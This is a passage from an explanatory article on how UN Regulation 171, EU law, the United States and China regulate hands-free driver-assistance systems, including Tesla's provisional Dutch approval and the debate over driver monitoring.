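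The clause on controllability comes close to Koopman's condition. It requires makers to account for the driver's reaction time, including after failures, so that "driver intervention can be safely performed at any time". The text doesn't specify a reaction time in seconds or the share of drivers who must be able to respond within it. It also keeps Regulation 79's caps on lateral acceleration and jerk, which by the earlier calculation leave too little time for a driver who needs one second to respond. An authority that applied the controllability clause literally would therefore have to require more than compliance with the caps. The text lists driver monitoring among the ways a maker may provide controllability.

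A system must check the driver's hands, eyes or both, and warn a driver who seems disengaged. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. This is a clear improvement on the 2018 text of Regulation 79, under which the car stops steering after a minute of ignored warnings. UNECE concedes in the introduction that monitoring cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement". Many of the drivers who hit the obstacle on the Gothenburg test track were disengaged in this way, watching the road but expecting the car to act.

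Makers must also give drivers material that explains what the system can and cannot do. UNECE admits that nobody can guarantee drivers will read or understand it. According to the introduction, makers should not market a system using terms that national authorities have judged misleading.

After sale, the maker monitors the system's performance and reports on it. A "safety-critical occurrence" is a collision with the system on that injures someone who then needs medical help, or that sets off an airbag or similar device. "On" includes stand-by, so the definition covers a car whose steering assistance has just cut out. It does not cover a car whose driver switched the system off a second before impact. The American reporting order would cover that crash, because it includes those within 30 seconds of the system being in use. A later supplement, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171*, gives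 authorities guidance on sharing incident reports through a common database. All 41 parties present voted for the supplement.

### How the amendments widened the route

The original Regulation 171 let a car change lanes or turn when the driver commanded or confirmed the manoeuvre, but left the section on manoeuvres that the car starts by itself blank. The World Forum has since filled in that section and relaxed the rule on keeping hands on the wheel.

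| Version | Main additions | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Continuous steering and speed control; manoeuvres the driver commands or confirms | March 2024 | 22 September 2024 |
| 01 series | Manoeuvres the car starts by itself; hands-free driving | March 2025 | 26 September 2025 |
| 02 series | Car-initiated manoeuvres away from motorways and during hands-free driving; stronger driver monitoring | June 2026 | Probably 28 January 2027 |
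| Supplement 2 to the 01 series | Hands-free driving on "highway-like" roads | Vote due in November 2026 | Mid-2027 at the earliest |

The 01 series lets a system withhold "hands-on requests", the reminders to hold the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists it as adopted, and a United Nations notice (2025) is consistent with its entry into force that September. A carmaker can now get approval for hands-free motorway driving without an exemption.

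The 02 series took longer to agree. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the Forum's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) adopted the draft in January 2026. China's representative asked why the regulation kept changing and whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the task force that wrote the draft replied that each series adds new uses and was never meant to correct safety deficiencies in the one before. This explains why the amendments came so quickly, but not whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough.

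The Forum approved the 02 series in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Countries then have six months in which a blocking minority can object before an amendment can enter into force (European Commission, 2025). A GlobalAutoRegs summary from November 2026 gives 28 January 2027 as the entry-into-force date for most pending amendments. The summary does not name Regulation 171, but the date fits a June vote.

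### Hands off on roads with cyclists

Regulation 171 defines a highway as a road that bars pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Many fast dual carriageways have such a barrier but do not bar pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026, GRVA approved a definition of "highway-like road" to cover them. Such a road has at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h and a barrier, and it has no junctions, railway crossings or pedestrian crossings at road level. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an earlier draft explicitly described these as roads that do not prohibit pedestrians and cyclists.

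GlobalAutoRegs summarises the conditions for hands-free driving on them:

- The speed may not exceed 130 km/h.
- The system must verify the road's characteristics over at least 500 m or 30 s.
- The maker must demonstrate that the car operates safely around cyclists.
- The car must ask the driver to hold the wheel at least 7 s before the highway-like section ends.

Seven seconds is long compared with the time a driver has in a silent failure, and at 130 km/h the car covers about 250 m in that time. But the warning helps only when the car knows in advance that the section is ending. Cyclists are harder for lane centering to handle. A car in the middle of its lane has less than a metre to spare on each side, and a cyclist just inside the lane edge takes up most of that. The car has to slow down, move over or change lanes, and at 130 km/h it closes on a cyclist doing 20 km/h at about 30 m per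 second.

Under the same supplement, a driver who has looked away counts as attentive again after looking at the road for at least 200 milliseconds. The San Antonio driver's last glance before the crash could have met this test. Another clause adds an assessment of changes in gaze direction, which might detect a driver who keeps glancing up and down, depending on how authorities apply the clause.

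Some experts in the working party criticized the idea. In the session reports filed with GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China's expert objected that the concept does not fit Chinese road classes, and Norway's expert asked what safety benefit it would bring. France's expert understood it to apply only to the 02 series. Late changes in June added highway-like roads to that series. They also let countries refuse some approvals under the older series from 1 September 2029, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The task force has paused its work until someone brings concrete proposals and practical experience.

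### European law and Tesla's exemption

The European Union makes the simplest kind of steering assistance compulsory. Under its General Safety Regulation, new car models have needed an emergency lane-keeping system since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024. The system warns of a lane departure and makes a brief correction. It switches on with the car, but the driver can turn it off. Since July 2026, all new cars have also needed a warning for distracted drivers. Neither rule requires lane centering.

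Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) goes well beyond this, and also beyond Regulation 171. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it provisionally under Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the exemption for new technology that does not fit the harmonised rules. The driver may take both hands off the wheel while the car chooses its own manoeuvres, on motorways, on rural roads and in towns. The 02 series does not allow that combination either, according to *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels non-profit that campaigns for safer roads.

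RDW tested the system for more than a year and a half on its track and on public roads. In explaining the approval, RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver remains inattentive, the system becomes temporarily unavailable.

Other member states may recognise the Dutch approval on their own territory, and nearly a dozen have done so. EU-wide approval needs a vote in the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, where national officials meet in private. Approval would also have effects beyond Tesla, because the European Commission would then have to seek changes to Regulation 171 to accommodate such systems. ETSC objects that a closed committee would in effect decide whether hands-free driving in cities becomes normal in Europe.

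The committee has discussed the file twice without voting. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the next meeting will be on 15 December. Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026) reports that the draft agenda for that meeting includes the words "with possible vote".

Approval requires yes votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. On 4 December France's transport minister said France would vote yes, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Tesla had persuaded some doubters by tightening its driver monitoring and renaming the system Tesla Assisted Driving. If the committee votes against approval, the existing national approvals lapse.

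France's support is important but may not be enough. Faisal puts the twelve countries that have approved the system at 28.7% of the population. France would add about 15 points, for a total near 44%. Germany would add about 19 more if it is not already among the twelve. Its transport minister backed fast approval in October, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Even with both countries, the total would fall slightly short of 65%, so Tesla would need at least one more country that has not approved the system nationally.

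Speed has caused as much trouble as steering. Tesla's software let drivers set a cruising speed up to 50% above the posted limit. Tesla has cut this to 10%, which lowers the maximum on a 50 km/h street from 75 to 55 km/h. ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on governments to reject the function. Regulation 171 bars systems that let a driver set a default offset above the detected limit, and allows only technical tolerances, such as for speedometer error. Read literally, this rules out even a 10% offset. Governments could still permit it through an exemption, but they would then be choosing to allow speeding, which has little to do with new technology.

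### The United States and China

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards instead of seeking type approval, and no federal standard covers lane centering or partial automation. In 2021, Congress directed the Department of Transportation to require automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and lane keeping assist in new cars, but NHTSA's 2024 rule covers only the braking. Federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary and mainly concerns Level 3 and above. The NTSB's calls for mandatory driver monitoring and suitable maximum speeds remain recommendations.

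That leaves recalls as NHTSA's main tool, and a recall comes after the crashes. NHTSA investigated Autopilot for more than two years before a recall, then opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked. American investigators do, however, publish much of what they find. Europe checks cars before they go on sale but, as ETSC complains, has no equivalent of the NTSB to examine how they then perform on the road. Much of ETSC's case against Tesla's system rests on American investigations, including one into Teslas that ran red lights.

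China requires approval in advance and sets its own rules. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft mandatory national standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2, planned to take effect in 2027. The draft distinguishes between systems that stay in one lane, change lanes, or follow a navigation route, and it would require checks on both the driver's hands and eyes. In April 2025 the ministry had told carmakers not to advertise assistance as autonomous driving. China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the country was following Regulation 171 closely while it developed its standard. Tesla began releasing its software to some cars in China on 4 December 2026.

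### The case for watching the eyes

Supporters of hands-free systems argue that hand checks are weak because a driver can satisfy them by tugging the wheel while reading a phone. Checking the driver's gaze is closer to what supervision requires. Supporters argue that if the car can establish that the driver is watching, it can safely offer more support.

RDW goes further, believing that "continuous strict monitoring" makes Tesla's system safer than other driver assistance and that using it correctly contributes to road safety. The second claim covers only correct use. Few people doubt that a car with good software and an alert driver is safe, but the experiments and recordings described earlier concern how people use such cars in practice.

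The baseline for RDW's comparison is also changing. Every new car in the EU now needs a distraction warning, so someone steering a new car by hand has some monitoring too. Tesla's monitoring may well be stricter, but its benefit does not depend on hands-free steering, since a carmaker could fit the same camera to a hands-on system.

### The case against

ETSC argues that drivers supervise a system less well the more capable it appears, and that monitoring can reduce this effect but not eliminate it. Norway took a more moderate position in the working party, welcoming the stronger monitoring in the 02 series but warning that hands-free driving and car-initiated manoeuvres may bring assistance "too close" to automated driving. ETSC reports that the United Kingdom and Japan wanted to pause work on the regulation while countries gained experience with the systems it already allows.

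Part of this objection is about fairness. In an automated car, the driver may stop watching, and the system must handle the road or give proper notice. The Forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), in the same week as the 02 series. A car with hands-free assistance can feel much the same to the driver as an automated car, but the driver gets no notice of a silent failure and remains responsible for the result. Crash statistics cannot settle whether this division of duties is fair.

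Critics also question the safety evidence and how much of it is public. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that independent research has found no safety benefit beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. The crash studies of partial automation support this, but they are too small to rule out a benefit and cover much older systems than Tesla's. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. ETSC also cites a Reuters report from June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data.

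RDW responds to the American investigations by pointing out that the European software differs from the American version, so the two are not directly comparable. This is reasonable, but by the same reasoning, safe miles driven in the United States are little evidence that the European version is safe.

### The fact they disagree about

Both sides accept that drivers tend to supervise a system less as it gets better. UNECE acknowledges this in Regulation 171, where it writes that "the better the system, the more likely the driver is to trust" it. The two sides disagree about how much of the lost supervision a driver-monitoring camera can restore, and whether the remaining loss outweighs the benefit of a car that makes fewer mistakes.

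An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to judge whether hands-free steering is safer. Suppose a hands-on system makes a dangerous steering error every 1,000 km and its drivers fail to correct 1% of them, which leaves one uncorrected error every 100,000 km. If a hands-free system makes such an error only every 10,000 km, it would be safer only if its drivers failed to correct fewer than 10% of them.

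| Share of errors that hands-free drivers fail to correct | Distance per uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| 4% | 250,000 km |
| 10% | 100,000 km |
| 20% | 50,000 km |

At 4%, the hands-free system is much safer than the hands-on system, even though its drivers are four times as likely to miss an error. At 20%, it is twice as dangerous, and an owner could easily drive for years without noticing the difference.

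Nobody has published the real share for either kind of system. The Gothenburg experiment cannot provide it, because its groups were small and the drivers faced an obstacle instead of a steering error. Nor can an authority's test drivers, because they are paid to watch for mistakes and have not spent a year learning to trust the car.

Article 39 requires a maker to show at least an equivalent level of safety, whereas ETSC wants evidence of a positive benefit and of no new risks. The same data could therefore be enough for Tesla's system to meet Article 39's standard but not ETSC's.

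China and Norway asked for evidence on safety in January 2026. GRVA's chair replied that the working party would welcome data from all delegations, and GRVA adopted the 02 series at the same session. The reports that Regulation 171 requires could help provide such evidence if manufacturers also disclosed how far people drive hands-free and hands-on, on which roads, and how often drivers had to correct the steering.
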